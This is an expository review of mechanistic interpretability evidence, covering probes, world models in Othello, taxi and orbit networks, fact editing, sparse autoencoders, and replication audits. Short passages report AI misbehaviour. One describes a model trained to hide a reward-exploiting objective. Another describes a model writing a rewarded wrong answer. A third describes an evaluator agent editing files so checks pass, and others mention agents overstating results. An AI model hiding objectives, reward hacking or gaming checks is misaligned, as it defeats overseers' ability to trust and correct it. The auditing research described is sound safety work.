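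Control tasks, which measure how well a probe learns random labels, have their own weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the network contributes nothing when a probe learns random labels. A network that clearly represents each word's identity also makes random labels easier to memorise.

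Probes were far more accurate on the trained Othello-GPT than on an untrained version of it. This comparison isolates the effect of training, so it is still needed alongside control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise.

### Maps of places and dates

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied linear probes to Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of places through a model, saved the activations at the last token of each name, and looked for a matrix W that converts the activations A into latitudes and longitudes Y. They chose W to minimise

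‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the second term discourages large weights, so that the probe does not fit accidents of the training examples. They did the same for dates. Their results support the decoding claim: a linear probe can recover approximate coordinates and dates from the activations.

To put such results in context, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the answers among the examples, trained the probe again, and measured how much lower the error was with the real answers:

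error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the shuffled task)

If a probe misses by 500 km on average with real coordinates and by 4,000 km with shuffled ones, its error is 87.5% lower with the real coordinates. But if the test places are absent from the training set, no probe could predict their shuffled coordinates, so the control only measures the error of guessing. Shuffling can test for memorisation only when the same places occur in both the training and test sets.

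A more serious alternative is that the geography comes from simple word statistics, since places in the same region tend to appear in the same texts. In their paper on definitions, Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, and they mention Gurnee and Tegmark's result when making this point. Comparing the language model's probe with one trained on those counts would show how much the model adds to them.

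Gurnee and Tegmark's critics also objected that the findings were only correlations. Chen, Gan and colleagues responded in *More than Correlation* (2023) by intervening on spatial representations in two other models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The interventions affected the models' next-word predictions and their performance on a task that requires geographical information. This is evidence that the models use these representations, but changing a model's performance is an easier test to pass than changing its answer to one predicted in advance. In a test like those on Othello-GPT, researchers would move a city's represented position from France to Japan and check whether the model then names Japanese cities as the city's neighbours. Because cities don't move, even a successful result would not test the rules claim.

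### A street map of Manhattan

Taxi rides offer a better test of rules, because every turn changes the taxi's position. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on rides through Manhattan. Each ride listed an origin, a destination and a series of turns, such as "N" or "SW". The best model was trained on random walks through the streets. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) describes the tests Vafa's team used and repeats them on that model.

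| Measure | What researchers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn | Count how many predicted turns are legal | 99% (Vafa's figure) |
| Implied map | Let the model generate whole rides and draw the streets it uses | 8.5% of rides include an impossible turn |
| Detours | At each turn, with a probability of 75%, force the legal turn that the model considers least likely | 63.1% of rides succeed |
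| Compression | Take two routes to the same intersection and check whether likely continuations of one are also likely after the other | A score of 0.524 out of 1 |

Compression tests whether the model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. If histories h and h′ end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation c with probability above a threshold ε after h should also have probability above ε after h′.

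The map that Vafa's team drew from the model's rides looked nothing like Manhattan, and they concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". A model can score well on single turns and still produce a bad map. If 1% of turns were wrong at random, about 40% of 50-turn rides would contain a mistake, and the map includes the mistakes from all the rides.

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the map inside the model and reached a different conclusion. They used the model's average activations at each intersection as the direction for that intersection, and could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model uses this representation, they changed the represented position to another intersection that was one move from the destination but required a different move. The model then chose the correct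 move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used a random intersection's direction.

They also tested the rules claim directly by setting the represented intersection, supplying a turn, and measuring which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of the streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3%. In a separate test, linear probes correctly predicted the next intersection in 89.2% of cases, all from starting points that were not in the probes' training data.

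According to the team, the model makes impossible turns because it loses track of its position. The 4,516 intersection directions overlap in a small part of the activation space, an example of superposition. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and another intersection can become more active. Many of these mistakes still lead to legal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

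The compression measure also depends on more than the position the model represents. In all 146 pairs of routes the team inspected, the model represented the correct shared intersection after both routes, yet 94 pairs failed the test. When the team kept the routes but moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score can therefore mean that the continuation is difficult, even if the model represents both routes as ending in the same place.

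If the failures come from a lost position signal, strengthening the correct signal after every move should repair them. Doing so raised the share of rides without impossible turns from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of successful detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. The lost signal therefore explains a good part of the failures, but much of the shortfall on detours and compression remained.

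The reply also applies mainly to the model trained on random walks. Vafa's team had trained other models on the shortest routes and on noisy versions of them. In those, Beckmann's team could reliably decode only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and the street probes were right in 23.5% and 12.2% of cases. For these two models, even tests on their internals support Vafa's verdict. A network trained only on sensible routes may not need a complete map, since knowing the rough direction to the destination is enough for most of its predictions. Both models did represent that direction, and changing the representation steered their rides.

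### Good orbits from the wrong law

Physics has rules that are far more general than a street map. Johannes Kepler described the shapes and speeds of planetary orbits in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between any two bodies:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Kepler's description is enough to predict where a planet will go next. Newton's law also covers situations outside the original data. For example, it predicts that the force on a planet would be a quarter as strong at twice its usual distance.

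In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues asked which kind of knowledge a network acquires when it learns to predict orbits. Their inductive bias probe tests how a trained network extends a small amount of new information:

1. The researchers choose a world model, such as Newtonian mechanics, that the network may have learned.
2. They create a new task whose answers depend on that world model, such as giving the force on a planet.
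3. They adapt the network to this task with a small number of examples.
4. They test it on other cases and check whether its answers follow the chosen world model.

Many rules can fit a few examples, so the network's answers on new cases show which rule it tends towards. This tendency is its inductive bias. The procedure is also called a probe, but here the researchers examine the adapted network's answers, whereas the probes used on Othello-GPT read a property from the network's activations.

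The network predicted orbits accurately, but the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law. The researchers looked for the law behind its answers using symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The resulting formula made no physical sense, and the network's apparent law changed with the task.

This is good evidence that the network had no general law of force ready for use on new tasks, but weaker evidence about what the network contains. Adapting a network changes it, and a few examples may not be enough to connect the new task to an existing representation. The taxi model also performed badly on tests of behaviour, yet it contained a fairly accurate map. The same may not be true of the orbit network, but an intervention could help settle the question. Researchers could look for a quantity in the original network that behaves like force, change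 it, and check whether the predicted orbit bends as it should under Newton's law.

### How general the rules have to be

These studies disagree partly because "rules" means something different in each world. No single formula describes all of Manhattan's intersections, so a complete list of street connections is a complete set of rules, and a model with nine tenths of the connections has nine tenths of the map. Othello's rule for trapping discs is the same everywhere on the board, but a set of local rules that covers every case gives the same results. Such a set counts as a model of Othello on an 8 × 8 board, although it would be useless on a larger one. The law of gravity differs from both because its value lies in covering cases nobody has listed.

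A partial or piecemeal world model can therefore be a real one, provided its supporters say which states and actions it covers. Beckmann and colleagues go further and suggest asking which abilities a network has, such as tracking its position or knowing the legal moves, instead of whether it "has a world model", because these abilities develop separately. In the training run they followed, the model learned which turns were legal and which way the destination lay before it could locate itself precisely. But almost any network has some such ability, so this looser vocabulary is safe only if each ability has a test that a network could fail.

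*A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026) describes such tests for small artificial worlds. One world has an 11 × 11 grid of states and ten actions. Transformers receive a starting state and up to six actions and must predict the resulting state. The researchers then test them on seven to twelve actions, on actions followed by their opposites, and on different routes to the same state. For the strongest claim, they require separate evidence that the output uses a state and that an action updates it. According to the subtitle, they found signals for the state but no "global affine closure", which would require each action to correspond to one operation, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, that works from every state. The networks may still update the state by a more complicated operation or by many local ones.

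*Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses chess as a harder test of behaviour. Networks must reconstruct the exact position from a list of moves, including details that are not visible on the board. The test games include random legal play, where the habits of human players are no help. To succeed on these games, a network should have to apply the rules rather than rely on typical positions it has learned.

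Some evidence suggests that networks also represent states that have not happened yet. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela represents the best moves for later turns and that, in certain positions, its choice of move depends on them. Leela receives the board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the current position. However, a network could represent a likely future move without computing the whole position that follows.

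### A test for language models

None of these studies yet fully tests rules in a large language model. Such a test could use a simple world described in text. For example, a model could read "The key is in the red box and the coin is in the green box. Anna empties the red box into the blue box." It should then place the key in the blue box and leave the coin in the green box. A correct answer is weak evidence, because the model may only have linked "key" with the last box mentioned.

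Researchers would first train a probe for each object's location and compare it with an untrained network. They would then change the key's represented location from red to green before Anna acts. A model that applies the rule should answer that the key is in the green box, because Anna empties only the red one, while a model that relies on the link between words would still answer "blue". Changing the coin's represented location from green to red should make a model that applies the rule answer that the coin is in the blue box. The researchers would read the locations again after Anna's action to check that the model represents the new state as well as giving the right answer.

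The experiment is difficult in practice because the original sentence remains in the text and the model can reread the old location. The Othello teams had a similar problem and had to change activations in several layers before the predictions changed to match. A failure could therefore mean that the intervention was incomplete, so researchers would need to show that the new location persisted until Anna acted.

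To support a claim about rules, the result would have to hold for objects, boxes and verbs that were not used to find the representations, and for longer chains of actions. Two different stories that end with the same arrangement should also lead to the same answers to new questions. After ablation of the parts that carry out the update, the model should still give the objects' starting locations correctly, but not their locations after they are moved. Together, these results would put the claim at level 5 for this small world. Claims that the model has rules for bank balances or planets would each need a separate test.

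## Whether the explanations help to predict and change behaviour

A researcher who knows how a network produces a behaviour should be better than others at predicting when the behaviour will fail, and at changing it without disturbing the rest of the network. The fair comparison is with a competent person who has the same network, examples and time but no explanation. Few studies of circuits make this comparison, and Wang's team conceded that someone could have thought of the prompts that confuse GPT-2 without knowing its indirect-object circuit.

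Such a comparison can neither prove nor refute an explanation. An intervention that includes some training may succeed because of the training, since fine-tuning, which means training a network further on new examples, reliably changes behaviour without any knowledge of how the network works. A correct explanation may also fail to improve on a simpler method. For example, knowing how GPT-2 finds the indirect object doesn't help someone who can get the right name by rewording the sentence.

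### Editing facts where tracing finds them

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of the model that recall such facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. The model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
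2. The model reads the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes it lose the answer.
3. The researchers repeat the noisy run with one saved activation restored, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

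They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats an MLP layer's output matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k, so that Wk = v. The key k\* for the Space Needle is the layer's internal activation at the last token of the name, averaged over several texts. An optimisation procedure then finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". The edited matrix is

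Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives v\*, as intended. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits changes to other memories. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often it kept the right answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

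| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method in the comparison that did well on all three measures. It also worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

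The edit is weaker evidence about where the fact was stored than it seems. The procedure chose v\* because it produces the new answer, so the edit might work even in a layer that had no part in recalling the old one. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can store a fact, but not whether it stored the original one.

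*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, whereas Meng's team had compared averages. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

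Those figures need some care because ROME hardly ever failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relationship when they measured success on paraphrases and when they replaced ROME with fine-tuning. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and across all these problems and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The clearest positive relationship appeared when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely imitates tracing but has little practical use.

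They attribute this to information building up in the residual stream, so that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They still think tracing correctly shows where a model carries information about a fact, but they treat where an engineer should intervene as a separate question.

### A reply from fact lookup, and a control with random heads

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing is a poor guide to editing, but attribute this to the kind of localisation it provides. Tracing measures only effects on the output, so it may favour the late components that turn an answer into output. They looked instead for the layers that look the fact up. They trained probes to predict the sports of 1,567 athletes from the model's activations, and picked the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those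 layers to make the model associate some of the athletes with a different sport.

On this account, if an edit changes only how the model expresses a fact, a differently worded question should still bring out the old fact. The original prompt can't test this, so Guo and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions after each edit. They also retrained the edited model on half of the old facts and checked whether the other half came back. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits to the lookup layers generally held up better than edits guided by tracing, edits to the whole model and edits to randomly chosen MLP layers. The comparison with random layers matters most because it rules out the simpler explanation that editing any MLP layers would work as well. However, the method requires a detailed analysis of each kind of fact first.

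Edits can also succeed in parts of a model that nobody had a reason to choose. An earlier team had made the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding fixed vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because probes on them best distinguished true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment and found that these heads did far better than random sets of 16. They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to be as effective as possible. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the model's heads, but so did editing many of the random sets. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five worked equally well, and none of the five had a high probing accuracy.

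The original advantage of the chosen heads therefore came largely from how the team edited them. Probing and editing used the same activations, so heads with noisy probes also received noisy edits. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage in multiple-choice tests, which measure the probabilities of given answers instead of what the model writes. A successful edit supports a claim about where a behaviour is located only if equally well-designed edits elsewhere fail.

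### Steering and detection with sparse autoencoders

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hope that their features will help to detect concepts in a model's activations and to steer its output. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on both tasks. For each of four layers across two Gemma-2 models, they sampled 500 concepts from a public list of automatically written feature labels. A larger language model then wrote texts with and without each concept.

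The score for detection is AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a judge model gives each output 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question therefore earns nothing.

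| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
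| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Choosing features with labelled examples made SAEs much better at detection, which suggests that many of the automatic labels were wrong or too narrow. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels were at least part of the problem. But even the better-chosen features only matched a method that counts words at detection, and they steered no better than before. The gap between detection and steering is clearer for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors and the worst steering methods. A direction that is useful for detecting a concept may therefore be a poor choice for steering the model towards it.

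Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They labelled features by matching them to the tags users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

| | AxBench | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | A sample of automatic feature labels | Tags that occur in at least 50 posts |
| Features | The one that carries each label | Those in the 50 best matches between features and tags |
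| Intervention | Add the feature's direction | Fix the feature's activation at a chosen value |
| Choice of strength | 14 settings, tried on 5 instructions | 20 settings, cross-validated on 20 instructions |

With these changes, features from several of the sites scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. In one example, the researchers steered with an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, and the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly.

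The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different features. Wu's team tested SAEs on concepts drawn from a list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching features. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their old automatic labels, so the gain came partly from the choice of features. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. LoRA might have done better on them too, but its score came from AxBench's original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well, but their reply does show that some labels correctly predict what a feature does to the output, which puts those labels at level 3 of the scale.

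Two other studies from 2025 tested whether SAEs improve probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, used 113 datasets and focused on conditions that should favour a method with ready-made concepts, such as few examples, mislabelled examples and test data unlike the training data. Probes on SAE features sometimes did best on individual datasets, but when a researcher could pick the most promising method for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the options brought no consistent improvement. Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar attempts to get around a model's safeguards, while probes restricted to a few SAE features did worse on those attempts. The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research lower priority.

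In all these comparisons, somebody had already named the concept, and most of the winning methods learned it from labelled examples. SAEs don't require the concept to be named in advance, so they might have more of an advantage when nobody knows what to look for.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created such a situation for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective when asked. Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it.

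The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. They used SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find the objective.

The result shows that people can uncover a planted objective with enough access, but not how much the internal access contributed. The training data included documents describing the flaws, and a team could find those without examining activations. Only one team worked without this access, so its failure may also have been bad luck. A better design would give some teams the weights without the data and others the data without the weights, with several teams in each group.

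*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of the tools. An AI agent investigates 56 models with planted behaviours, using different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that use only prompts and replies. For behaviours of this kind, there is not yet clear evidence that access to internals works better than prompting the model well.

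Companies also examine internals when they assess new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes a training episode in which the model repeatedly worked out that the answer to a maths problem was 24 but wrote 48, a wrong answer that the training had rewarded. Researchers found that SAE features associated with panic and frustration were active in episodes like this. They had already noticed the behaviour in the model's written reasoning, so the features only helped to explain a known case. To test whether the features can predict such behaviour, researchers could use them to pick out episodes before anyone reads them, and compare the results with a search for phrases such as "I keep writing".

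### Whether to judge the field by usefulness

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that attempts to reverse engineer whole networks had made disappointing progress. They recommended starting from a problem that matters for AI safety, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting. Researchers would move to more complicated methods only if those did better. Such a task gives researchers a result that doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation looks. AxBench illustrates the benefit by testing SAE features, which people had been judging largely by whether they made sense.

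Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month. He argues that engineers need real understanding to diagnose failures, and that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Patience is reasonable, because a few years is a short time for a project of this size.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether partial explanations should already be useful. If a rough explanation of a model gives no advantage, one might doubt that a more exact one will. But some uses may require a complete explanation. Ruling out a hidden objective, for example, requires knowing about the parts of the model that nobody has examined. People can also succeed at practical tasks by controlling a model without explaining it. Prompting did best in AxBench's steering comparison, although it doesn't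 reveal how Gemma-2 represents a concept.

Nanda and colleagues' approach is better at exposing methods that don't work, and it sets a condition under which a line of research counts as having failed. Supporters of full explanation could set one too, for example by naming a behaviour that they expect to predict from a circuit but not from prompting or probes. The most informative tasks would be those without labelled examples, because the simple methods lose their main advantage there.

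## Audits, replications and how to grade a claim

Few published claims about circuits and features get a practical test, so readers usually must judge them by what the papers report. Several teams have examined how far the papers allow this by checking whether authors state their assumptions, whether the code runs, and whether the same method finds the same circuit twice.

### Unstated assumptions

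In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers, including Wang's on the indirect-object circuit and Bricken's on sparse autoencoders. None had a section on identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which the evidence singles out the claimed cause. Six discussed them in part, and four stated none. Five papers treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and another three did so in part. The other two, including Makelov's on subspace patching, were about flaws in existing methods.

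Lin and Liu summarize the problem as "validation is not identification". A validation measure records what changed when researchers intervened. Identification requires a reason to attribute that change to the proposed mechanism rather than another. For example, if patching a head changes the answer, this is evidence that the head normally carries the answer only when the patch has not activated a normally inactive pathway. The patch in Makelov's copying network did activate such a pathway.

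Lin and Liu want authors to follow economists, who normally state the assumptions behind a causal estimate so that critics can challenge them. Authors would say in the abstract whether their claim is causal, list its assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the indirect-object circuit, one assumption would be that the circuit contains every route to the answer.

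The audit is fairly weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and a single coder rated them. They also made mistakes. They write that Wang's team patched 10 heads, although the circuit has 26, and they fault the team for not engaging with an objection that Makelov's team published later. They also rate Wang's paper as having no test that could have refuted its claim, which is hard to reconcile with the failures that the team reported on its own completeness test.

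In a second sample of 30 papers, two coders again found no dedicated section, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. They agreed about how far the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a validation measure in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding scheme would also lower agreement.

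### Running the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) ran the code of 30 interpretability projects. Ten were public repositories by human researchers, including Meng's work on editing facts. AI agents had produced the other 20, of which half repeated published studies and half explored open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. An AI evaluator went through a checklist three times for each project, and an item passed only if it passed every time. Three team members used the same checklist by hand, with one person per project.

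Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the conclusions match the results and the plan. Both figures combine human and AI projects, and a single faulty or redundant block of code was enough to count a project as failing. Human projects passed 79% of the individual checks on average, and the two groups of AI projects passed 75% and 76%. The problems also varied greatly in severity.

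| Problem | Example | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code | No scripts for the probing and attack experiments in a study on erasing concepts | Humans |
| Broken file | A notebook on how models track beliefs does not open | Humans |
| Undisclosed selection | A score of 0.66 came from the first 20 examples, and the full data gave 0.72 | AI agent |
| Conclusion contradicts result | "Strongly supports" an indirect-object circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance | AI agent |
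| Worse than a random control | Ablating the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as a random ablation | AI agent |

The problems in the human examples make the results harder to check, but they don't show that the results are wrong. Both cases in which the data contradict the claim come from AI agents. The most common coherence failure was a lack of error bars or statistical tests, which affected all 20 AI projects and four of the ten human ones.

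The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems people had found, and 51 they had missed. When it could not run the code, its agreement with people fell from over 80% to about 45%. In early trials it sometimes edited a project's files to make a check pass, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. A pass on the generalisation checks means little, because one successful example on a new model was enough to pass.

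### The same search on different data

Code can run perfectly and still return a different circuit when the prompts change slightly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how often this happens with attribution patching and its variants. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 with a billion parameters, on three tasks: the indirect object, choosing a later year, and matching a verb to its subject. For two circuits with sets of connections E₁ and E₂, the overlap is

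J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Random resample of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

At an overlap of 0.56, two circuits with 20 connections each share about 14 of them. At 0.80 they share about 18. Resampling may reduce overlap more than new prompts do because it repeats some prompts and omits more than a third of the original set, so it works like a smaller dataset. The paraphrasing figures exclude the verb task, so the rows are not fully comparable.

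Part of the instability comes from the network. When the team measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 exactly, the effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. Gradient-based estimates varied by more than their average size. The search then averages these scores and applies a cut-off, so a small difference in score determines whether a connection is included in the circuit.

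The choice of settings can matter even more. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. One of these circuits had 10 connections and another had 28, yet they shared only three. A researcher who had tried only one of these two settings would have seen no sign of the other circuit. The overlaps on the indirect-object task were similarly low, but they are less informative because none of those circuits explained the model well. They had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

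Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. By contrast, Seth and colleagues describe circuits from the same family of methods as highly stable under resampling. The difference may arise because their software scores whole components or neurons instead of connections, and a head can stay in a circuit while its connections change. Confirming this would require comparing both approaches on the same prompts.

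A stable circuit can still be wrong, because a method with a consistent bias produces the same error every time. Stability also doesn't rule out other circuits that explain the behaviour equally well.

The wording of a claim affects how much evidence it needs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) contrasts "some circuit of at most k components suffices" with "no smaller circuit suffices". A single working circuit proves the first statement, however researchers found it. Proving the second requires ruling out every smaller circuit. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and the number of combinations keeps growing steeply as the sets get larger.

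### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

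*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from Méloux's group, argues that interpretability methods produce similar findings in networks that have learned nothing. It tests BERT, an early language model, with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. A probe's success can be harder to dismiss this way, because a probe may do much better than chance and still no better than it would on a random network.

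The proposed remedy is to apply the whole method to the trained network and to B randomised copies. A standard way to turn the comparison into a p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised copies of the network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network, each of which tests a different rival explanation. For example, using a partly trained network shows whether the finding depends on the later stages of training.

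Many claims would fail such a test, but the paper calls passing it "a low bar". A small p-value shows that training made a difference, but not which of several explanations is true. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses for later testing.

### What the proposed standards would reject

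Other proposals cover every step from experiment to claim. Mechanistic Validity, a website with no named authors, grades claims on five kinds of validity. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for guidelines that the research community would keep revising. Joshi and colleagues match each claim to a rung of Pearl's causal ladder.

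| Standard | What it would reject | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Validity | A claim that goes beyond its weakest kind of evidence | 13 published claims |
| Predict-Intervene-Validate | A mechanism that fails a prediction fixed in advance | One mechanism, by its author |
| Auditable guidelines | A claim with no intervention, no null comparison or only hand-picked examples | Worked examples |
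| Causal ladder | A causal claim that rests on correlation | Common methods, with four papers cited as cases |

Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* lists five things to check: whether the proposed part is clearly defined (construct validity), whether the measurements are reliable (measurement), whether the part causes the behaviour (internal), whether the result holds elsewhere (external), and whether the description stays within the evidence (interpretive). For example, a claim based on an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.48 would fail on measurement if random vectors scored 0.44.

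Mechanistic Validity is the only one of the four standards that has been broadly tried on published work. Its *Case Studies* rates the indirect-object circuit and the Othello board as "causally suggestive" and features from sparse autoencoders as only "proposed". It gives its top verdict, "validated (within scope)", to the account of modular addition, on the grounds that the account explains every weight matrix. That is too generous, given the gap in the 2023 account and its later revisions. *The Five Validity Types* also states that no published paper has reached "validated", so detailed criteria evidently don't prevent graders from reaching different verdicts.

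Bugaud's procedure leaves less room for judgement. Researchers register a prediction and test it on new networks, then intervene with controls, then check whether the claim holds under new conditions without retuning. Bugaud tried this on a mechanism in Elman networks, which are simple networks that read a sequence one item at a time. The blind predictions reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks. Of Bugaud's 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 missed thresholds fixed in advance, so the procedure can reject claims. But it requires a population of similar networks, so it suits research on modular addition much better than a claim about one commercial model.

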